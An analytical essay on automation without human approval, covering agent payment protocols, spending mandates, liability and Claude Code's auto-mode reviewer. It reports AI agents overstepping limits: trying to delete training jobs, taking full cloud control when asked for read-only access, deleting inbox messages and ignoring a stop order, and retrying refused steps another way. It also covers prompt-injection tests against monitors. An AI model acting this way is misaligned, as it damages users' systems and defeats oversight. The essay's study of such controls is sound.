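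X appealed, and in July it settled with the WFA, which promised not to revive GARM or start anything similar. X continued its case against the other defendants. The US Justice Department backed the appeal in August, arguing that the judge had analysed the harm wrongly (Koenig 2026, *DOJ Backs X Corp.'s 5th Circ. Advertiser Boycott Appeal*). In early November Mars, CVS and other brands asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal, arguing that X had sued only because it lost customers to competitors (Perlman 2026, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*).

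In April 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust law, and eight states accused the ad agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of agreeing on common brand-safety standards instead of competing to offer clients better ones. All three settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2025 the FTC had reached a similar order with Omnicom and its acquisition IPG. After these settlements it reached one with Havas, so its orders covered all six big agencies.

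The FTC's complaint is about competition between agencies for clients, while X's is about its lost advertising. The dismissal of X's case therefore doesn't refute the FTC's, and the settlements don't prove that anyone boycotted X. The FTC's best evidence is what people in the industry said, such as an executive's statement that on brand safety "media agencies have to put competition aside". But no court tested that evidence at trial, and only one commissioner voted for the complaint, because the other was recused. Critics argue that advertisers and their agents have a free-speech right to choose where their ads appear, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC and Eight States Settle With Ad Agencies Over Alleged Boycotts* (2026).

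The orders bar the agencies from relying on lists that sort publishers by political viewpoint, by a third party's journalistic standards or by their commitment to diversity programmes. Fraudulent content is exempt. An advertiser can still ask its agency for a list based on such criteria, but the agency can't offer that list to another client. An employee who spent a minute on each of 12,000 sites would need 200 hours to judge them this way. If 50 clients each needed their own list instead of sharing one, the work would take 10,000 hours. JPMorgan had the staff for its 200 hours, but a small advertiser may leave the choice to the software.

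## Payments made by AI agents under limits set in advance

When a bank's software authorizes a card purchase, a person has normally chosen what to buy. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes Google's system for payments by AI agents, points out that existing payment systems assume a human clicks "buy" on a trusted website. An AI agent that shops for someone can click "buy" itself.

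Sometimes the buyer still reviews and approves the finished cart, which is ordinary pre-approval. In other cases the buyer sets limits and leaves. AP2's examples include buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, and buying two concert tickets for up to $1,000 as soon as they become available. The agent has to buy the tickets quickly because other people will buy them within minutes. The buyer could usually approve the shoes by phone a few hours later, so leaving that purchase to the agent is mostly a matter of convenience.

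### The main schemes

A merchant that receives an order from an agent needs to know whether the agent is genuine and what its user has allowed it to buy. Card networks and technology companies have built several overlapping schemes for checking both.

**Visa** concentrates on identity. Before an agent can go live in the Visa Intelligent Commerce programme, Visa must approve the company behind it, and the company must register the agent and use Visa's tokens in place of real card numbers. Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the agent attaches a digital signature to each request it sends to a shop. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the shop or the company that runs its servers compares the signature with Visa's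 registry of approved agents. A valid signature identifies the agent but doesn't show whether it has understood its instructions.

**Mastercard**'s programme is called Agent Pay. The company's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* describes tokens with controls on each transaction, and data that show the merchant the cart's contents, the spending limit and how long the permission lasts. In March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, developed with Google. It links the consumer's identity, instructions and purchase in one tamper-resistant record, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*.

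Google's payment protocol for AI agents, AP2, stores the buyer's limits in signed records called mandates. Its newest version, 0.2, added purchases made while the buyer is absent, as Nawrocki (2026) explains in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. Google has donated AP2 to that alliance, an industry standards body. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair its payments working group, according to the FIDO Alliance, so the rival schemes may converge.

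**OpenAI** and the payments company **Stripe** launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 for shopping inside ChatGPT. The buyer confirmed the order there, and the shop received a payment token that worked only at that shop and up to a maximum amount. Visa says its own protocol complements this one.

### One purchase with the buyer absent

AP2's documentation includes sample records for a pair of gold sneakers costing $199. With their timestamps, they show how a purchase would go:

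1. The agent drafts the limits: one pair, in one size, from one shop, for at most $200. The buyer reads them on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software instead of a language model, and approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. This creates two signed mandates. The checkout mandate lists the item and the shop, and the payment mandate gives the maximum price. Both expire after an hour and work only with this agent's key.
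2. The buyer leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a description of it, including the $199 price and a 30-day return policy.
3. Thirteen seconds after the buyer's approval, the agent signs a payment mandate for exactly $199. It sends this to the company that holds the buyer's card details, such as a digital wallet. The wallet checks the price and the shop against the buyer's limits, then issues a token for this payment.
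4. Six seconds later, the agent signs the final checkout mandate and sends it to the shop with the token. The shop checks that the cart hasn't changed and that it meets the buyer's limits. AP2 leaves it to the shop whether to deal only with known agents, so the shop might also check a signature such as Visa's.
5. The shop's payment processor sends the purchase to the card issuer, whose software approves or declines it. The request can carry a signal that an agent made the purchase. An issuer with doubts can demand further proof of identity, which brings the buyer back.
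6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

If the buyer disputes the charge, the mandates and receipts show what the buyer approved and what each company received. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* doesn't cover how to decide the dispute.

The shop can also refuse to proceed if it isn't sure what the buyer wanted. AP2's *Flow Examples* describe an error message for this, after which the buyer has to approve the actual cart. This step is only for exceptions, and most purchases can be delayed until the buyer responds.

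If the shop in the example had to add 8% sales tax, the total would be $214.92, which is over the limit. The wallet would reject the payment, and the agent would need a new mandate. A buyer can avoid such interruptions by setting a higher limit, but this risks a larger loss.

### Limits as a defence against a misled agent

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message misleads an agent into following somebody else's instructions. They therefore treat every language model, including the buyer's own agent, as a potential attacker. All checks must run in ordinary code, and the limits are meant to cap the loss if the agent makes a bad choice.

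A spending cap works only if someone tracks the total spent under it. A compromised agent could sign three separate carts under one $200 mandate and spend $597. AP2 forbids agents to do this and recommends that ordinary code check each mandate before signing it. It allows wallets, networks and processors to reject overlapping mandates but doesn't require them to. Floor limits and trading firms' order limits had the same weakness, so checking for overlap should probably be compulsory.

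AP2 lets a mandate set a total budget for repeat purchases. If a mandate allows twelve monthly purchases of up to $100 within a $1,000 budget, the wallet should approve ten purchases at $100 and refuse the eleventh. The wallet therefore has to keep a record of what the agent has already spent.

The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum for one purchase in cents, so the $200 limit appears as 20000, but its examples show 100.50 for the same field and 1000.00 for a total budget, apparently in dollars. A developer who put 20000 in the budget field, meaning $200, could authorize $20,000. AP2 is still at an early version and this is easy to fix, but the Citigroup trader's $444 billion basket also began with a number in the wrong units.

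### Spending mandates and floor limits

A spending mandate, like a floor limit, is an amount set in advance below which payments need no human approval. Both can invite abuse just below the limit. A seller who learns that an agent may spend $200 has a reason to charge $199 for shoes that normally cost $150. AP2 offers some protection because it sends the maximum price to the wallet and the payment processor, but not necessarily to the shop. The protection is weaker if the shop processes its own payments or the agent reveals its maximum while bargaining.

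In some ways a mandate is a better control than a floor limit, which applied to all of a merchant's customers. A mandate covers one agent and can specify the item, the shop and the date, and the issuer's software still authorizes every payment, whatever the amount.

The comparison with floor limits fails because a mandate removes more checks. In 1968 a customer buying shoes for $40 had looked at them and probably tried them on. The floor limit removed only the bank's check on whether the card was good. A mandate also removes the customer's own look at the goods, and a maximum price is a poor substitute for that. If the mandate names one exact product, little can go wrong, but the agent has little to do except wait for the price to fall. Vaguer instructions are more useful. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives the example of a holiday for under $3,000. Within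 that budget the agent could choose the airline, accept a nonrefundable fare and add travel insurance without asking again.

### How much agents buy, and how well

Purchases made while the buyer is absent seem to be rare so far, and the examples that companies publicise are mostly first transactions. According to ATXP's *Verifiable Intent*, a vendor's article, Mastercard and the bank Santander completed Europe's first live payment by an AI agent in March 2026. DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* mentions agent-led business transactions in Australia and New Zealand in April. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), American Express published its own framework, Intent Intelligence, on 13 October and told a trade publication that nobody was using it live yet.

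PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that half of Americans say they have made a retail purchase with some help from AI, but only 24% would let an agent both shop and pay. In an August survey cited by ABC Money, 58% of respondents worried that an agent would buy the wrong item and 60% worried about overspending. Few of the respondents in these surveys can have tried buying through an agent.

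None of the card networks appears to have published how many purchases agents make, or what share of them end in fraud or a dispute. Disputes would undercount agents' mistakes, because someone who gets the wrong shoes will often just send them back, and the shop will record an ordinary return. Fraud models could also flag legitimate purchases, since an agent that books a holiday in several separate charges could look like a thief. Marking a purchase as an agent's could help the issuer avoid this, provided its model has been trained on enough agent purchases to recognise normal ones.

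In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to test how these affected AI agents' choices. All the models favoured the top row but differed on which column they preferred. Rewording a product's description slightly to appeal to an AI buyer could substantially increase its share of sales. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. The result still matters for mandates because a seller can reword a listing without breaking any of the buyer's limits, as the shoes still come from an approved shop and cost less than $200.

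### Who pays for the wrong shoes

Suppose a buyer asks an AI agent for the best deal on running shoes under $200, and the agent pays $199 for a pair the buyer would never have chosen. In Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, lawyers use a similar case and ask whether the purchase was "authorized". The buyer did authorize the agent to buy shoes, but exactly what the buyer asked for may be harder to prove.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that software can't be held responsible under existing US law, so somebody other than the agent will have to pay. A credit cardholder can legally dispute a charge for goods that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. The federal rules for debit cards cover unauthorized transfers and payment errors, but not disputes over goods. Neither set of rules helps much with the running shoes, because the shop delivered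 exactly what the agent ordered.

The parties have taken different positions:

- **Merchants.** Retailers such as Target treat an agent's choices as the customer's own, according to PYMNTS. A shop that sent what the agent ordered has a good case for keeping the money.
- **Banks.** In September 2026 six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, complained that liability was unclear and that dispute procedures left out some of the companies involved. The chargeback process, for instance, has no obvious place for the company that built the agent.
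- **Card networks.** Mastercard presents its records as evidence for settling disputes, which doesn't settle who should bear the loss once the facts are clear. American Express has gone further and promised to protect cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error.
- **Regulators.** At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). That would cover an agent that spent $250 under a $200 limit, but not the running shoes.

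The American Express promise applies only to registered agents that send the company the customer's authenticated instructions, and customers must first try to return the goods where they can. Claims may also fail if the instructions were subjective, with words such as "best" or "really nice". If an agent bought silver sneakers instead of gold, the purchase would probably be covered, but a bad choice by an agent asked to find the best deal might not be. A mandate that named the gold pair would have blocked the silver one before payment. The promise therefore protects customers least when their instructions are subjective, and automatic limits are also weakest in those cases.

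There is a reasonable argument for making AI providers pay for bad choices within the limits as well. Only they control how the agent chooses, and liability can change what companies do. Some British banks built new controls once they had to refund scam victims. The objection is that a provider can't easily tell whether the agent made a mistake or the buyer changed their mind. A provider facing many claims might make its agents ask for approval before every purchase, which would protect buyers but remove much of the reason for using an agent.

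If an AI agent buys the wrong shoes, the customer can often return them, but returns don't help with a nonrefundable fare in a $3,000 holiday. The Legal Context Protocol, a newer scheme, records the terms that the merchant offered and the agent accepted, and halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. Someone still has to set the threshold for high-value purchases. If it is $1,000, an agent can buy a $900 nonrefundable ticket for the wrong week without anyone seeing it first.

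## What the cases share, and whether AI agents meet the same conditions

Software decides card purchases, bank transfers, share trades and ad bids without a person approving them first, and most of the time this works. Five conditions limit the damage when it goes wrong: the software can take only a few kinds of action, each decision has a maximum loss, someone can reverse a mistake, errors are detected quickly, and an identifiable party pays for them. The last row of the table, a deadline set by somebody else, is different because it makes prior approval impractical but doesn't make automation safer.

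| Condition | Card purchases | Instant bank transfers | Share trading | Ad auctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few possible actions | Yes: approve, decline or ask for proof of identity | Yes: send, refuse or (in the UK) hold | Yes: buy, sell or cancel, but in any amount | Yes: bid or don't |
| Capped loss per decision | Yes: the card's limit | Partly: a limit the customer can raise | Since 2011, if the broker's limits work | Yes: the bid and the budget |
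| A way to undo it | Yes: refunds and chargebacks | Seldom, once the thief has the money | Seldom: exchanges cancel only absurd trades | Money sometimes, the view never |
| Fast, reliable feedback | Partly: fraud reports can take weeks, and false declines often stay hidden | Poor: some scams take 18 months to surface | Good for large errors, poor for small ones | Good for spending, poor for where ads appear |
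| A party that pays | The issuer or the merchant | In the UK, both banks | The trading firm | Mostly the advertiser |
| Deadline set by others | The customer at the counter | In the EU, the law | Faster rivals | The exchange |

No field meets every condition, and each field's troubles match the conditions it failed to meet. Floor limits capped each purchase but not the total, and issuers could wait a week for the first sales slip, so thieves made many small purchases. Knight Capital had a limit on its account but had not connected it to the orders. Advertisers knew how much they had spent but didn't learn which videos had carried their ads until journalists looked.

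When a condition was missing, people mostly added it instead of going back to approving each decision. Bank transfers are the exception. They are so hard to reverse that British law now gives bank staff time to decide on a suspicious payment before the money leaves the bank.

Feedback in trading is fast only when the mistake is large. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, describes how a researcher at Two Sigma Investments modified live trading models without adequate oversight for nearly four years. The firm settled SEC charges for $90 million in January 2025. Small changes to a model can produce orders of normal size at normal prices, which automatic limits let through.

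Strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another. Suppose software makes *n* decisions an hour, each decision can lose at most *c*, somebody stops the software after *T* hours, and people later recover a fraction *u* of the money. The most it can lose is

$$n \times T \times c \times (1 - u)$$

Ad software can bid thousands of times a second because each bid risks only a fraction of a cent. An AI agent that may spend $200 at a time, buys ten things an hour and runs unwatched for eight hours could lose $16,000, or $8,000 if shops refund half of it. A total budget of $1,000 would stop it after five purchases, no matter when someone checked. This calculation doesn't work for actions whose harm has no limit, such as deleting a database.

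### Rules beforehand or payment afterwards

Lawmakers can make whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards (liability) or require precautions beforehand (regulation). Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, an economic analysis of accident law, named four considerations that decide which works better:

- whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk
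- whether the parties could pay in full for the harm
- whether anyone would sue them
- what each method costs to administer

An invented example shows why the ability to pay matters. A trading program has a 1% chance a year of causing $100 million of harm to others, and a control costing $200,000 would remove the risk. The expected harm is $1 million, so the control is worth buying. But a firm that owns only $10 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $100,000 and it saves money by going without the control. If victims sue only half the time, the expected loss drops to $50,000. A regulator can require the control if it knows the control works.

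Liability works well for card fraud because banks know far more than officials about how their customers spend, banks can afford the losses, and a cardholder only has to make a claim, not go to court. Liability worked badly for naked access to share markets, because a faulty program could send hundreds of millions of dollars of orders in two minutes, more than a small trading firm could pay for.

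Shavell concluded that activities posing serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules, while liability is enough for most everyday accidents. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he argued that using both is generally better, because regulators know too little to reduce risk by the right amount and liability is too weak when injurers can escape a lawsuit or can't pay. US brokers are subject to both, since the Market Access Rule requires them to have limits and they still bear their own trading losses.

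AI agents have features that favour each approach. The company that built an agent knows more than any official about how it makes choices, and a large AI company could pay for most bad purchases. But a developer with a dozen employees can connect the same model to a hospital's records, and could never pay for the harm if the agent published them. Victims may also have trouble finding who is responsible when the model, the surrounding software and the tools come from three companies. Card networks, banks and merchants haven't yet agreed who pays even when an agent simply buys the wrong item.

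### People left with the exceptions

Limits and rules leave people to deal with whatever the software can't settle. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, explained why this is hard to do well. Plant designers automated what they could because they thought operators were unreliable, then left the operators the remaining tasks, often with little support.

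An operator who only watches gradually loses the skill to take over, and taking over needs more skill than normal because something is usually wrong by then. It also requires knowing what has been happening. People who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. At Citigroup in 2022, the desk covering for the usual monitoring team had taken over only eight minutes before the mistaken order.

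Watching for rare faults is also hard. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention to a display on which little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down readings without taking them in.

If a computer decides faster than a person and considers more factors, nobody can check in real time whether it is following its rules. A person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. People could check the details only if the computer worked at a pace and by methods they could follow, even if these were less efficient.

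Bainbridge's advice depends on how quickly things can go wrong:

- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically.
- If the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a person can shut it down.
- If a failure takes only seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system.

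Automatic trading pauses follow this advice, because a market can stop for five minutes without much harm. Other processes, such as an aircraft's flight, have to be stabilised instead. An AI agent may need either treatment, depending on its task. It can be stopped safely while drafting a report, but stopping it halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new system could leave both systems unusable.

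To keep operators' skills up, Bainbridge suggested running the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practising on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they see so few real faults. A bank that sends its fraud analysts some purchases at random gets a similar benefit, because the analysts keep seeing what ordinary purchases look like.

### The argument for letting agents act

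One response to these difficulties is to drop the human check. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that competition will push people to do this whether or not it is wise. Gwern was responding to the idea of keeping AI safe by building only "tool AIs", which give answers and leave every action to people.

The economic half of the argument relies on Amdahl's law, by which the slowest step limits the speed of the whole process. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, faster software can at most double the program's speed. As the software improves, replacing the person eventually becomes worthwhile, even with software that is worse in several other respects.

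The New York Stock Exchange is good evidence for this. Its floor traders could get customers a slightly better price, but customers moved to electronic orders and the floor kept shrinking.

A person may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they chose among the moves it suggested. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost games through the person's mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move. People now mainly prepare openings before the game. In the terms used for payments and trading, they have moved from pre-approval to rule-setting.

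The other half of Gwern's argument is that agents will be more intelligent. A program that can choose which examples to learn from, or how long to work on a problem, gets better results from less data. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose not to act, in which case it does the same as a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back.

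That assumption is a serious weakness, since an agent may have to make an expensive mistake to learn that it should have held back. Choosing training examples is much less dangerous than moving money, so a company can allow the first without the second. High-frequency trading programs run with almost no human involvement, but they can do little except buy, sell and cancel.

Gwern also uses Knight Capital to argue that a fast trading firm can't involve many people in its decisions. But Knight's staff had 89 minutes before the market opened to read the warning emails, and the most important missing control was an automatic limit, so speed wasn't the firm's main problem.

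#### How much does approval slow an agent down?

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user before each action that might matter. In auto mode, a second program reviews those actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code.

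If removing a step raises output by 25%, that step took 20% of the time, because 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. The true share could be smaller, because developers who choose auto mode may already have been more productive, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure how useful they are.

Waiting for approval a fifth of the time is a modest delay compared with electronic trading, which would be impossible if it had to wait for a person. But if the agent's own work became ten times faster and people didn't speed up, approval would take 71% of the time instead of 20%, and removing it would more than triple output. So Gwern's argument gets stronger as agents improve.

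### Do trading controls suit AI agents?

If people can't approve everything an agent does, they could limit it the way brokers limit trading programs. In *Useful Is Not Governable*, the blogger meelod uses Knight's unread emails to argue that once software acts on its own, people should focus on deciding what it is able to do. According to the same post, others have proposed circuit breakers and high-frequency trading controls for agents. Much of this transfers easily. An agent can have a total budget, a kill switch, a small trial before wider use, and a named person who authorises each new version.

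The CFA Institute objects that most governance frameworks assume clear approval points and identifiable decision-makers, whereas agents make thousands of small decisions continuously. Trading programs also decide continuously, and European regulators responded by requiring firms to test and authorise the program rather than each order.

A better objection is that one simple check works for every order because each has a price and a quantity, while an agent's actions have no common unit. An agent can use the same tool to email one customer or 40,000, and either email may do serious harm depending on what it says.

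Even in finance, guardrails may not keep up with the scale or novelty of AI uses, according to FMSB (2026), a standards body for wholesale financial markets. It wants coders, traders and managers to remain accountable for what the machine does, as they are for other trading. It also says that highly autonomous trading systems without human supervision don't exist yet in financial markets, so there is no record of how existing controls would perform on them.

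### Actions, losses and ways to undo them

Anyone writing a rule about what an agent may do needs some list of what it can do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, collected 538 tools from 36 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside services. An agent can discover new tools while working. Yan calls the resulting problem "semantic, not numerical", because the user must judge what an action means rather than whether a number is too high.

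Yan had a language model label tools by what they do, such as reading, deleting, sending or spending. Its main label matched the human judges' label for 90 of 100 tools it had not seen. It got the full set of labels right for only 69%, although the test deliberately included difficult tools. The model was given only each tool's description, which could be wrong or written to mislead it.

The rules people write can be much broader than they look. Anthropic found that by June 2026 almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts with "python". Since a Python program can delete files or send data, such a rule permits nearly everything. A trading firm with the same kind of rule would set no limit on orders from an approved program.

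The loss from one action can also be very large. Anthropic describes one of its own agents trying to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and delete jobs that were training models on hundreds of graphics processors. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing records, chose a role with full control of the cloud account. That choice would have done no immediate damage but would have removed the limit on what later actions could do. Auto mode stopped both actions.

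#### Few actions are irreversible, but agents take many

Most agent actions can be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, and classed only 0.8% as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

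Even if each action has only a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that takes 100 actions has a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. Real tasks differ a lot, so some agents will take none and others, such as those that send emails, will take many.

Agents' work is also unusually easy to check in programming. Developers can run code to see whether it works, compare it with the previous version and review it before anyone uses it. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in the sample, which means that much of the reassuring evidence about agents comes from a field where their mistakes are easier to catch.

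### What people catch when they approve actions

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work in a practice environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

| Who blocked the dangerous command | Sessions |
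|---|---|
| Both the person and auto mode | 137 |
| Auto mode only | 800 |
| The person only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The share the testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They would have added little as a backup to auto mode. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, which would have raised the combined rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

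Anthropic sells the product and wanted to justify the change, so an independent repeat would be useful. The testers also knew the code wasn't theirs, which may have made them less careful than at work, but the gap is very large.

Yan's experiment gave a different result. Its 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action themselves, and others had a model review the actions. The rest first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

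The participants who set rules were the least protected, blocking about 40% of the unwanted actions. That was 20 percentage points less than those who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the automated review. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they usually said yes. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

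Setting rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once setup was included. It's not clear why people who had set rules approved more than those who hadn't. Perhaps having chosen "ask" made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of those differences.

People who approved each action in Yan's study blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones, while Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. The difference is probably partly due to how often something was wrong. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were unwanted, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to Bainbridge's display on which little happens. Boredom can't be the whole explanation, because the testers blocked only 17% even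 early in the session. Commands in a programming language are also harder to judge than "send this message".

People review better when they have something substantial to review. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Approving a plan is one decision with visible consequences, like authorising a new trading program. This rate doesn't show whether users spot dangerous plans, though, since most rejections may happen because the approach is inefficient or isn't what the user wanted.

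*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to agents, recommends that tools treat repeated approval as a possible sign of fatigue rather than preference, and show more clearly what an action will do and whether it can be reversed. It also recommends letting users rule out a whole approach, because an agent that is refused one step may try the same thing another way.

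### When software does the approving

Auto mode is a form of exception handling in which software also picks the exceptions. It blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. The agent then looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval. Some actions, such as sending a company's secrets elsewhere, are meant to stay blocked even if the user asks for them.

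The evidence from real use points the same way as the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

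In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the share of synthetic attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Another firm made 720 attempts to mislead the agent with hidden instructions, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence of auto mode's effect, because only about 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models without it. The firm had also developed the attacks against an older model, whereas a determined attacker would develop them against the current one.

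If agents attempted 1,000 dangerous commands, then at the rates in Anthropic's experiment, people would let 864 through and auto mode would let 110 through. Even 110 is too many if one of them can destroy a company's records, so the company still needs limits that work whatever the reviewer decides, such as an account without permission to delete the backups. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

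### From approving to interrupting

As users gain experience, they more often let the agent work and step in if they don't like what they see. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by their 750th session. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the moment the agent stops.

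Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving actions to actively monitoring them. It argues that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, because that would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Its later experiment supports the criticism of approvals. It is much less certain that monitoring works better, because nobody seems to have measured how often users interrupt before harm is done.

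The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These reasons don't suggest that users are mainly looking for danger. Skipping approvals may also explain some of the increase, because a user who can no longer refuse a request has to interrupt instead.

The agent can also stop on its own. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stops to ask the user questions more than twice as often on very complex tasks as on very simple ones. This resembles the card networks' "referral", except that the agent decides when it needs help, and it may be confident when it is wrong.

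Interrupting also requires a working stop control. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and although she noticed quickly, it ignored her instruction to stop. Under European trading rules, a firm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately, and alerts must appear within five seconds. An instruction typed to an agent has no such guarantee, because it works only if the agent reads and obeys it.

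Staff cannot interrupt an agent while they are asleep. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight, and staff review the finished pull requests in the morning. An error made at 11 p.m. may therefore go unnoticed for nine or ten hours. That delay is reasonable if the agent can only propose changes, but much riskier if it can also change live systems.

### Who is waiting for the agent?

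Most work that people give to agents has no deadline set by others. Software projects have due dates, but a program is still useful if someone reviews it a few hours later. Exceptions include buying concert tickets that will sell out within minutes. Anthropic's sample also included agents trading cryptocurrency and agents responding to fire emergencies, although some of these may have been tests.

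So people stop approving agents' actions mainly because there are too many requests and they get tired of reviewing them. Gwern would probably answer that competition creates deadlines, since a company whose agents wait for approval will fall behind one whose agents don't. That happened in share trading, where the fastest firm takes the whole profit. Most businesses don't depend on speed to that degree, and a company that releases a program a day after its rival can still sell it.

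Without an outside deadline, a company can choose which actions wait for approval. An agent could do its reversible work overnight and leave the rest for a person. If 0.8% of 500 actions are irreversible, about four would be waiting in the morning, few enough for somebody to review carefully. Software would have to identify those four, and it would sometimes miss one.
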